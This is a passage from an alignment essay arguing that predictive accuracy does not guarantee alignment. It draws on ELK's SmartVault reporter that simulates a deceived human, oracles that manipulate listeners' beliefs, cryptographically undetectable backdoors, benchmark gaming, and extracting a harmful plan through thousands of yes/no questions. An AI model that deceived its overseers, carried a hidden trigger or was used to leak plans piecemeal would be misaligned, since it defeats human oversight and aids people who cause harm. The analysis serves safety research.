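*Formal Inner Alignment Prospectus*, a post on an alignment forum, contains a similar case. If developers swap the labels inside the loss function, this is obviously an outer alignment failure, but swapping the labels in the training data has exactly the same effect. Reading the formula for the loss is therefore not enough to tell whether the target is right, because a developer can write the log loss correctly and still feed it the wrong labels.

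A user who knows about this swap can easily undo it by reading "cat" as "dog". Other bad targets lose information the user needs. Let *s* be the state of the world, *f*(*s*) the target and *g*(*s*) what the user wants to know. A perfect prediction of *f*(*s*) also determines *g*(*s*) if each value of *f* goes with only one value of *g*, as it does with the swapped labels. If the target is the same in two states where the user's question has different answers, even a perfect prediction of the target won't let the user tell those states apart. Shah's other example, in which the loss rewards labeling humans as gorillas, has this problem if real gorillas are also labeled as gorillas.

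### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where the lost information matters. An owner keeps a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI system operates. Part of the system is a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict the footage that would follow. People judge whether samples of predicted footage look good, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches for actions that this model rates highly.

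Many of the possible action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might allow a thief to take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The predictor's forecast of a diamond on its pedestal would then match the camera footage exactly, even though the diamond is gone. In the notation above, *f* is the image and *g* is the location of the diamond, and the same image is consistent with two locations.

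The owner could install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because it may fail against a sufficiently capable system. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

They look for the missing information inside the predictor. To forecast the footage correctly after the picture goes up, the predictor must somehow take into account that the camera no longer shows the room. The developers could therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on cases that people understand, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

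This training could produce at least two reporters. The first, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, translates the predictor's internal account of the room into human terms. The second, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

| Case | Diamond still there? | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
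|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief visibly fails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thief visibly succeeds | No | No | No | No |
| Labeller misses a visible theft | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thief covers the lens with a convincing picture | No | Yes, if anyone labels it | No | Yes |

In the first two rows, people believe what is true, so the reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Developers who train only on such cases cannot tell from the loss which reporter they have. If they include the last row, they have to label it with what a deceived person believes, and the loss then favours the simulator.

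Ordinary labelling mistakes also favour the human simulator. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 training labels are wrong, and that each reporter assigns 99% probability to its answer. The human simulator predicts all 10,000 labels correctly, including the wrong ones, and has an average log loss of 0.010. The direct translator, which answers truthfully, predicts only 9,950 labels correctly and has an average log loss of 0.033, so the accuracy criterion ranks it below the human simulator.

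Better labels would rule out some bad reporters, but not all. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person run the vault, try to fool the observers and then label what really happened. Suppose a camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that people could think of, and the operator exploits one that an observer didn't consider. A reporter that simulates this observer would lose points, but one that simulates an ideally thorough observer, who checks all hundred, would not. The second reporter would fail only when the vault's AI exploits something no person understands, such as an unknown physical effect in the camera's memory chips.

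Letting AI assistants teach the labellers more science extends this limit, but the predictor may still learn facts about the world more efficiently than people and their assistants can discover and explain them. Christiano and colleagues also consider searching for the model of the world that would let people predict best, and having the labellers adopt it. In the worst case, that model has no part that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and the labellers can no longer say what happened to either. These problems don't show that training is likely to produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues deliberately reject any method for which they can imagine a failure, and they find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate directly. Their argument establishes that accuracy on checkable questions cannot justify trusting the reporter.

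The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* again tries to distinguish a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to stay there. It proposes telling them apart by how the model arrives at its prediction, since the prediction is the same in both cases.

### Text as the target

Language models have the same problem. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues describe a language model's "camera" as everything between the world and its training data: what people put on the internet, what a program collects from it and what developers filter out. A user who conditions such a model can specify only that a certain text exists, not that it is true. If the prompt contains a news report of a cure, the model infers what most probably produced the report, which might be a cure, a hoax or a short story.

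In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested whether language models' answers were true. They distinguish two reasons why a model might produce a falsehood. One is that it has not learned something well enough. For example, when asked for 1,241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14,812, which is wrong by a factor of about ten. A better predictor would make fewer such errors. The other reason is that the false statement is likely in the training text. A better predictor of that text should produce more of these errors, which they call imitative falsehoods.

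The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, written so that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the second-largest of four GPT-3 models answered that it would shatter into a million pieces, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The best combination of model and prompt that Lin and colleagues tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The larger models did better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception, so odd phrasing probably didn't cause the drop in truthfulness.

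The scores also depend on Lin and colleagues' definition of a truthful answer, which is one that asserts nothing false. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would score 100%, so they measured informativeness separately. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 70% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully but only 4% of SimpleQA questions correctly. Both figures could be called the model's factual accuracy, but neither measures whether its answers match its beliefs.

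The 2021 trend has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update by Lin and colleagues, found that the most capable models now often scored highest. The best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Even base models seemed to improve with size. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) found that in some families of base models, truthfulness first fell as reasoning improved, then rose with it. The turning point was about 3.5 billion parameters for Pythia and 7 billion for Falcon. Phi and Gemma, two families trained on carefully selected text, showed no fall at any size tested. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), all leading models are now past the turning point.

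So it was wrong to expect larger text predictors to keep becoming less truthful. The web also contains corrections of popular myths, and a good predictor can recognize from a prompt that a careful answer is likely to follow. Since 2021 the web has also contained TruthfulQA itself, which makes the rise in truthfulness scores harder to interpret. But base models are still trained to predict text, so they give a myth a high probability wherever it is the likely next sentence, and they would predict less accurately if they didn't. Lin and colleagues' update also found that base models scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that much of the truthfulness of current systems comes from later training towards a different target. Another remedy would be to mark in the training data whether a sentence is true or merely something someone said.

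A truthfulness benchmark also sets its own right answers, and models can learn to pick them in unintended ways. *Gaming TruthfulQA* showed that a simple decision tree could pick the right answer on the old multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. The 2025 update replaced that version with pairs of one true and one false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) then found that six features of the answers' style, such as length and negation, were enough to pick the true one 68.9% of the time. For example, the word "nothing" appeared in 61 true answers and no false ones.

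Namjoo and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognize true statements from the internal representations of several language models. They tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer was written in the style of a typical true one. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on the full benchmark chose the true answer 27% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. After training on a subset without most of the stylistic clues, it reached 45%. Another, built on SmolLM2-1.7B, rose from 43% to 63%, but some classifiers hardly changed. "This is true" and "this sounds like a correction" had fitted the training labels about equally well, as had the two reporters in the vault example.

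### Scoring the listener instead

An oracle's answer has to be understandable to a person as well as accurate. Stuart Armstrong, who has written about controlling oracles, noted that a strictly accurate answer may be useless. An oracle asked what will happen to a bridge could list the future positions of all its atoms. The list would contain everything the engineers want to know, but they could not understand it.

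An alternative is to score an answer by its effect on the listener. Armstrong saw that this invites manipulation, because the oracle then gains from saying whatever produces the right reaction. This can happen even if the desired reaction is a true belief. Suppose the chance of a flood is 0.3, and the mayor believes only half of any flood risk she hears. Applying the Brier rule to her resulting belief *b* gives an expected loss of 0.21 + (*b* − 0.3)², so the oracle minimizes its loss by reporting a risk of 0.6, twice the true figure.

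| Oracle's report | Mayor's belief | Expected loss, scoring the report | Expected loss, scoring the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.2325 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Scoring the oracle on its report rewards the honest answer, even though that answer leaves the mayor misinformed. If the score depends on her belief instead, it rewards a false answer that leaves her with an accurate belief, and it would equally reward a frightening story or a forged photograph if that worked better on her. If she later learns that the oracle exaggerates, she will discount its reports further, and the oracle will have to exaggerate more.

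Armstrong suggested that an oracle's goal could be to make people's beliefs more accurate while leaving their values almost unchanged. This would define an accurate answer without requiring the position of every atom, and would forbid the oracle from persuading people to adopt its goals. He claimed only that it removes part of the risk. The designers would still have to distinguish people's beliefs from their values, and a true answer about how a factory treats its animals may change both. They would also have to decide which beliefs count. If a diamond is stolen but the camera still shows one, telling the owner only "it's gone" makes their belief about the diamond more accurate and their belief about what the camera will show less accurate. It is the better answer because the owner cares more about the diamond than the image, so which beliefs count depends on the owner's values.

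### Whose error a bad target is

A defender of the accuracy criterion can reply that the user is responsible for all these failures. In the vault example, the owner asked the predictor about images, and it predicted them correctly. If the owner wanted to know about the diamond, they should have asked about it.

Readers of *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize*, which offered $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse, argued about what counts as the right answer. One pointed out that GPT-3 will readily invent a remark by Otto von Bismarck about the attack on Pearl Harbor, which happened decades after his death. Nobody holds this against the model, the reader wrote, because truthfulness is not its goal, but the same output would be an alignment failure in a system built to give correct information. Someone replied that such a case is a failure of outer alignment, so people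 should blame themselves rather than GPT-3, but that the results could still be catastrophic.

The announcement itself treats every task on which better text predictors behave worse as evidence that the objective, next-word prediction, is not outer aligned. The contest's results paper, *Inverse Scaling* (2023), presents 11 datasets with this pattern. The later TruthfulQA scores show that this pattern can reverse in larger models, so it is weaker evidence about perfect predictors than the announcement suggests.

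The defender is right that the predictor did nothing wrong, but the reply changes the criterion from "aligned if accurate" to "aligned if accurate about a well-chosen target". Choosing the target well requires knowing what the user wants, and the accuracy criterion was attractive because it seemed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

How much this concession matters depends on the use. It hardly matters for a rain forecast, because a gauge in an open field records nearly what people want to know. Hubinger and colleagues add that a model known only to predict what its cameras will show would still be very useful, provided that nobody picks actions just because their predicted footage looks good. Choosing the target also does not require a full theory of human values. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to plain questions of fact, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and the owner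 of the SmartVault knows that this is the question. But training needs labels, and in the cases that matter most, the only available labels record what the camera shows or what people believe. Nobody knows how to supply the right target in those cases, so it is hard to call training on the wrong one the user's error.

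## Which questions the accuracy is measured on

Even with a well-chosen target, a predictor can be right on some questions and wrong on others. Any figure for its accuracy is an average over a scored distribution, meaning the range of questions on which someone measures accuracy and how often each one comes up. Let *D*(*x*) be the share of question *x* in this distribution, and let ℓ(*M*, *x*) be the expected loss of a model *M* on that question. The model's overall loss is

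*L*(*M*) = Σ *D*(*x*) ℓ(*M*, *x*)

Changing the question distribution *D* can reverse the ranking of two models even if their answers stay the same. Questions outside *D* don't affect the measured accuracy.

### What an average hides

Suppose a dam has a 99% chance of failing tonight and a model puts the chance at 1%. The excess log loss is the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the reported ones:

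0.99 log (0.99 / 0.01) + 0.01 log (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats

A nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithms are natural. If the test contains 999,999 other questions, all about fair coin tosses, and the model answers those perfectly, its average excess loss is 0.0000045 nats. A second model is right about the dam but says 55% for every coin toss, which gives it an excess loss of 0.005 nats per toss. Its average excess loss is about a thousand times higher than the first model's, but anyone living below the dam would prefer the second model.

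| Share of dam questions in the test | Average excess loss, model wrong about the dam | Average excess loss, model wrong about the coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000045 | 0.0050 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0050 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.045 | 0.0050 |

The ranking reverses once dam questions make up about one question in 900. Drawing more questions from the same distribution doesn't change this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same average. A developer could instead require a low loss on every question, but checking this means finding any exceptions, which sometimes nobody can do.

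### Inputs that no test reaches

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it held back from training and finds it as accurate as the company promised. But the company has planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by altering a few insignificant digits of the application.

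The company can build the backdoor with digital signatures. In a signature scheme, a secret key produces signatures and a public key lets anyone check them. The company adds a signature check to the finished classifier. The check treats part of every application as a message and the rest as a possible signature on it. If the signature is invalid, as it almost always is, the classifier answers as before. If it is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the company chose. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key.

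Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for any training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. A black-box test only submits inputs and looks at the answers. The proof shows that no such test can, in a reasonable time, find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, so their measured accuracy is practically the same.

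Someone who read the classifier's code might notice the signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a second construction that this inspection would not reveal, but they prove this only for certain simple networks that have one hidden layer and start from random features. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can tell the result from a network trained without tampering, even with access to all its weights.

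The bank could defend itself by demanding proof that the company ran the right training procedure with properly generated random numbers, but this works only if the bank already knows which procedure it wants. It could also add noise to each application and average the classifier's answers. The noise has to be larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, but too much noise makes the classifier useless on ordinary applications.

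*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on a different kind of attack, in which the attacker influences the model only through the labels of some training examples. The model must learn the trigger rule from those labels during training. A defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the same procedure and learn the rule too. If a rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every backdoor that worked for the attacker was also reconstructed.

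This result doesn't help the bank, because its supplier wrote the backdoor into the code or the random numbers. Kaneko's defender also starts with examples of the trigger, which an ordinary accuracy test would be very unlikely to contain.

All these proofs concern deliberate sabotage, and they do not imply that ordinary training produces anything similar. But they do prove that two systems can have the same accuracy on every test anyone could run, even when one serves its users and the other serves whoever holds the key.

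### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model can also fail on untested questions when nobody has interfered with it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. For solar systems not in its training data, the model predicted positions with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean the predictions accounted for all the variation.

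The researchers then trained the model a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For each of five samples of solar systems, they searched for the formula that best described the model's force predictions. They found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which depends on only one of the masses and not on distance. With a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly, the search found the correct law in every sample.

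Similarly, models trained on the board game Othello usually predicted legal moves, but when Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one. Its original training had scored only its predictions of the next move, so it had learned enough about the board to make those predictions.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the orbit model's failure to its design (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026). Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so their model had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise to the positions during training, and varied how many past positions the model could see. When the model saw only two, its internal activity encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.999). When it saw a hundred,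 its activity encoded the force less well (about 0.9) but encoded the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly.

The model that fitted ellipses, as Kepler had done before Newton, was also the better predictor, because predictions from a long record are less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the models by accuracy on orbits would therefore pick the one that had not learned Newton's law. That is the right choice for predicting orbits, but it might be the wrong one for working out where the planets would go if the sun lost half its mass. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model of the underlying forces would do better in situations unlike its training data. They conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of how the world works.

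### How the choice of questions changes forecasting scores

Forecasting real events is the most practical test of a predictor, and the results depend heavily on the choice of questions. The safest method is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that accepts forecasts only on questions that are still open, so no model can have seen the answers. In its first results, language models did worse than superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

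Waiting for events to settle a forecast can take months, so researchers often run a backtest, asking a model about past events as if they were still in the future. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can leak. Sometimes the answer can be deduced from the fact that the question can already be graded. Suppose someone in 2025 grades a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the answer is already known, it must be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had a similar flaw.

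Search engines leak answers too. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American electoral politics, although the date had no special connection with politics until the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that achieved a Brier loss of 0.108 in a backtest, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers acknowledged leaks in 1.65% of its search results, which could matter when the gap is only 0.003.

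The mixture of easy and hard questions can determine which forecaster ranks higher, even without leakage. Paleka and colleagues consider a test in which half the questions are about rare events with a 5% chance and half are about events with a 50% chance. Always reporting these base rates gives an average Brier loss of 0.0475 on the first half and 0.25 on the second. Suppose one forecaster predicts all the rare events perfectly but reports the base rate for the others, while a second reports the base rate for the rare events but reduces the loss on the others to 0.15. Their overall losses are 0.125 and about 0.10, so the second ranks higher. The first would rank higher if rare events made up more than about 68% of the test. If the rare events are earthquakes or bank failures, many users would prefer the first forecaster anyway.

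Calibration can be an even worse guide. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope. One of them does, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't show which cardinals are more likely to win. A better-informed forecaster gives five favourites a 10% chance each, and one of them wins. These 10% forecasts come true 20% of the time, so this forecaster looks badly calibrated, even though it scores better than the first on both Brier and log loss.

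Many questions can also depend on the same event. For example, 100 questions might all resolve to yes if one candidate wins an election and no if the other does, with each candidate equally likely to win. An honest forecaster reports 50% on every question and has a Brier loss of 0.25. A gambler who reports 100% on all of them has an expected loss of 0.5, but half the time the gambler's loss is zero and beats the honest forecaster's. If many developers enter many models, the top-ranked model may simply have guessed the election correctly.

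The questions are also spread unevenly across topics. Paleka and colleagues tabulate 6,402 ForecastBench questions, and 3,220 of them come from one database of armed conflicts. These follow a few fixed templates, such as whether the number of incidents in a region will rise.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's benchmark has two kinds of questions. A program generates dataset questions from sources such as share prices and conflict counts, while market questions come from prediction platforms. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions, which the institute considers a better test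 of judgement. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to compare them with the AI systems on different sets of questions.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines what a score on ForecastBench's market questions measures. The benchmark gives forecasters a recent market price for each of these questions. Scores run up to 100, and Epoch AI notes that 50 corresponds to an uninformed guess. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but they would have scored 70.9 by copying it. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to demonstrably beating it, but neither result would survive a correction for 527 tests. About half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so the market had already nearly settled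 them.

Dominus also found that the superforecasters' published score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although they had made no new forecasts. The score on market questions is

100 × (1 − √(*a* + *C*))

where *a* is the forecaster's average Brier loss minus the market's loss on the same questions, and *C* is the market's average loss on the benchmark's whole pool of questions. The superforecasters' *a* stayed at −0.0173. As harder questions entered the pool, *C* rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 and their score dropped. This doesn't change anyone's rank on a given day, because *C* is the same for everybody, but it makes scores from different months hard to compare.

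Rankings also change as questions resolve. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March, but by April three of them had fallen below. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the comparison.

AI systems and human forecasters rank differently on other sets of questions. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that in September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. In a different Metaculus contest, described in Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots. That difference was far too small to be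 statistically significant, but four of the professionals each beat every bot.

The best AI systems are now about level with the best people on questions of these kinds. Their accuracy on other kinds of questions is less clear. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) notes that the top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September. One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance do happen, but repeated underestimates suggest that methods which work for elections and share prices work less well for AI.

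### Forecasts about the option nobody takes

People often want forecasts to help them choose between actions. A town might ask how likely a flood is if it builds a levee, and how likely if it builds a spillway. It will build only one, so only one forecast can be scored. Prediction markets have the same problem, and refund bets whose condition never comes true.

Suppose the true chance of a flood is 20% with the levee and 5% with the spillway.

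| Model | Forecast with levee | Forecast with spillway | What the town builds | Excess loss on the scored forecast | True chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20% | 5% | Spillway | 0 | 5% |
| Misleading | 20% | 40% | Levee | 0 | 20% |

Both models have a perfect record on every forecast that anyone can check, but the misleading one leaves the town with four times the risk. The argument that a perfect predictor cannot steer events depends on every distorted answer reducing its measured accuracy, and the distorted answer here does not reduce it. A defender of the argument could count the forecast for the unbuilt spillway as an error, since it is wrong, but then the loss would include a quantity that nobody can observe.

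The town could fix this by sometimes choosing at random, with a known probability for each option, and dividing the loss by the probability of the option chosen. Both forecasts would then count in full on average. With a 1% chance of building the spillway regardless of the forecasts, the misleading report of 40% would have an expected excess Brier loss of 0.01 × (0.40 − 0.05)² / 0.01, or 0.12. But the town would have to accept a small chance of building whichever option looked worse. That risk is tolerable in a test of two web page layouts, but not in a choice between a safe dam and a dangerous one.

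Even an accurate conditional forecast may answer the wrong question. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The answer could be yes because a bad economy helps the opposition win and then continues, even if the Democrats' policies do no damage. A voter, however, wants to know what their vote would cause. One proposed remedy is to have an AI forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in who wins. At least one company tries something similar, but no study has measured how well it works.

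About a year before that article, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are now using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to compare AI systems' ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play on, so they can see what happens with and without the change. Outside a game, they could see only one of those outcomes, so forecasts about the other would be hard to score. Forecasts of events fifty years away are almost as hard to score, because the answers come too late to help anyone decide whether to trust the model.

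### Prompts that come from no data

When a user types something that nobody has written before, the right prediction is hard even to define. If *p* is the distribution of texts, then the probability of a continuation *y* after a prompt *x* is

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*x*, *y*) / *p*(*x*)

This formula is undefined when *p*(*x*) is zero, and when *p*(*x*) is tiny, the result depends on details that no amount of ordinary text would reveal. For example, if a prompt has a probability of one in a trillion, two distributions can differ by at most one in a trillion on every event and still give completely different predictions for what follows that prompt.

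*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* gives three definitions of the right probabilities, and each has a difficulty. The first, a universal prior updated on the training text, covers every prompt, but because the prior is probably malign, almost nothing would count as outer aligned. Finnveden thinks a definition of optimal performance should usefully divide the work between finding a training objective whose optimum is safe and finding a training process that gets close enough to that optimum. This is a sensible way to choose a definition, but it makes the meaning of "optimal" depend partly on what is useful to alignment researchers.

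The second definition, how people would generalize from the text, works for systems well beyond human ability only if some method extends human judgement that far. Finnveden mentions a proposal by Christiano, *Learning the prior*, that might do so. We would have to solve many alignment problems before we could be confident that it works, so this definition assumes much of what the accuracy criterion was supposed to provide.

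The third option, which Finnveden prefers, scores the model on unseen text from the possible histories in which someone had trained it on the same data by 2020. GPT-3's training text contains so much detail about our world that all these histories would closely resemble our own. The 2020 cutoff excludes distant futures in which humanity's descendants simulate their ancestors. Finnveden leaves some choices open, such as how to count a history that contains several copies of the model.

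This definition can go wrong for prompts that hardly any of those histories would contain. Finnveden's example is a prompt with the correct factorization of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody had publicly factored when he wrote in 2021. A user might type in the factors years later, after someone had found them. But the definition covers only histories up to 2020, and the few that contain this text would be very odd, perhaps because someone had secretly built a powerful quantum computer. An optimal predictor would have to continue the text as if it came from one of those histories, and its answer might be useless or misleading in our world. Finnveden is unsure whether this would be a problem in practice.

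The example is extreme, but people consult powerful predictors about things that no existing text contains. If someone gives a model the first half of a correct proof that no human has found, predicting the text most likely to have followed it in 2020 is a poor way to find the second half.

### Weighting questions by their stakes

An obvious repair for the dam example is to count important questions more heavily. If *w*(*x*) is the weight of question *x*, the loss becomes

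*L*(*M*) = Σ *D*(*x*) *w*(*x*) ℓ(*M*, *x*)

In a set of a million questions where each coin toss has a weight of 1, the model that was wrong about the dam scores worse than the one that was wrong about the coins once the dam question's weight reaches about 1,100. Weighting the questions still rewards honest forecasts, because multiplying a strictly proper scoring rule by a positive weight doesn't change which report has the best expected score, as long as the weight depends only on the question.

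The weight given to a question must not depend on the question's outcome. Suppose a town multiplies its predictor's Brier loss by ten whenever a flood occurs, because missed floods are much worse than false alarms. If the true chance of a flood is *p*, the expected loss of reporting *q* is 10*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest at *q* = 10*p* / (1 + 9*p*). For a true chance of 10%, the best report is 53%, so the town would be training its predictor to exaggerate the chance of a flood.

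Weights make no difference to a predictor that is perfect on every question in the distribution. They matter for real models, which have limited capacity and always make some errors, because they influence which errors training removes first. Weights also make testing harder. If a thousand questions in a million have a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of 1, the weighted average is about as reliable as an ordinary average over 4,000 questions, because so much depends on the heavily weighted ones. Weighting cannot help with questions that never receive a score, such as the forecast for the unbuilt spillway.

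The weight of 1,100 is a judgement about how many small errors on trivial questions are as bad as one large error about the dam. It doesn't follow from any fact about the dam or the coins, and whoever sets it has to decide how bad it is for people to drown. Choosing a penalty for wrong answers also required a value judgement, but only about one threshold, whereas weights require one about every question. An insurer would base the weights on the value of the property below the dam, and the tenants who live there would base them on lives. A farmer further downstream would ask for a separate question about the fields.

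Developers could base the weights on how much worse off people would be if they acted on a wrong forecast. But fully defining "worse off" requires describing what those people value. Developers could have another model estimate the stakes, but somebody would have to supply training labels for that model too. It may also be impossible to judge the stakes from the question alone, since a student and someone planning an attack may ask the same question about a chemical reaction.

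Weighting questions roughly by importance is still much better than not weighting them at all. Almost everyone agrees that predicting a dam failure matters more than predicting a coin toss, and a weather service that knows its users can say openly that it counts floods a hundred times more than drizzle. But a general-purpose oracle answers people whose interests conflict, on subjects its developers did not foresee. The developers would have to decide whose losses count, and for how much, before they could say which of two imperfect models was more accurate.

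## Accurate predictions of harmful outcomes, plans and agents

A predictor that is right about every question that matters to people may still correctly forecast a disaster, explain how to cause one, or predict what a hostile agent would write. Accuracy is a good criterion for forecasts of disasters. It is a worse one for plans, and worse still for predictions of hostile agents, because an exact prediction of what an agent would write is the same text the agent would have written.

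### Forecasts of disasters and instructions for causing them

If a dam has a 99% chance of failing tonight, the people below it need a predictor that reports 99%. The forecast doesn't make the dam more likely to fail, and a reassuring answer would keep people from evacuating. Some forecasts do help cause what they predict, such as a forecast of a bank run, but most warnings help people. Developers who rewarded pleasant predictions instead of accurate ones would train predictors not to give these warnings.

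A plan differs from an outcome because someone can carry it out. An engineer and a saboteur might both ask where a dam is weakest. The correct answer is the same for both, and it gets the same score for accuracy. By Christiano's definition, an oracle that tries to help the saboteur operating it is aligned with the saboteur. An oracle can therefore be accurate and aligned with its operator while helping to flood a town.

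Limiting the oracle to "yes" and "no" does not prevent this, because a user can combine many answers. Shah suggested that a system is safe if none of its possible outputs could hurt anyone. One "yes" can hardly hurt anyone, but *n* answers can single out one of 2ⁿ possibilities, so 20 are enough to find the right setting among a million. A user could also extract a written plan one character at a time, by asking about the shortest plan that would work. With an alphabet of 32 symbols, each character takes five questions, such as whether it is in the first half of the alphabet. A 2,000-character plan takes 10,000 questions, which a program could send in under an hour at three a second. Someone who already has a rough plan needs fewer, because they can ask whether each version would work and keep the changes that get a "yes". This spares them experiments that are expensive and easy to notice.

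Developers can look for such sequences of questions and have the oracle refuse to continue. A refusal protects the town, but it is scored as a missing answer on a test of accuracy. To decide when the oracle should refuse, developers have to judge which plans are harmful and whose interests count, and they can't settle either question by measuring accuracy.

### Operators who always take the best-rated action

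An oracle can also become part of an agent without producing a plan. Suppose its operators list the actions open to them, ask it to rate each one, and always take the action with the highest rating. If *Q*(*a*) is the rating of action *a*, they take

*a*\* = argmax *Q*(*a*)

which means the action for which *Q* is largest. An agent built to maximize *Q* would do the same thing in every situation. The oracle outputs only numbers, but together with operators who never overrule it, it works as an agent.

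The SmartVault searched for highly rated actions in this way, and the danger came from a bad target. Always taking the best-rated action also causes problems when the target is right but the ratings are slightly off. Suppose 10,000 actions are equally good, and the oracle rates each on a scale of 100 with a normally distributed random error whose standard deviation is 5 points. A test on randomly chosen actions would find small errors that cancel out on average, but the operators take the top-rated action, which is the one the oracle overrates most. The largest of 10,000 such errors is on average about 3.85 standard deviations, so that action will on average be about 19 points worse than its rating. If some actions are better than others, the gap shrinks, but the search still favours actions that the oracle overrates. The operators can reduce the problem by comparing a few actions that they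 understand and using the ratings as one piece of evidence among several.

### How a predictor works out who wrote a text

A hostile agent can become involved even if nobody asks for a plan or obeys a rating. This can happen because, as Hubinger and colleagues explain in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a predictor conditioned on some text first infers which hidden facts about the world would most probably have produced that text, then predicts what else those facts would produce.

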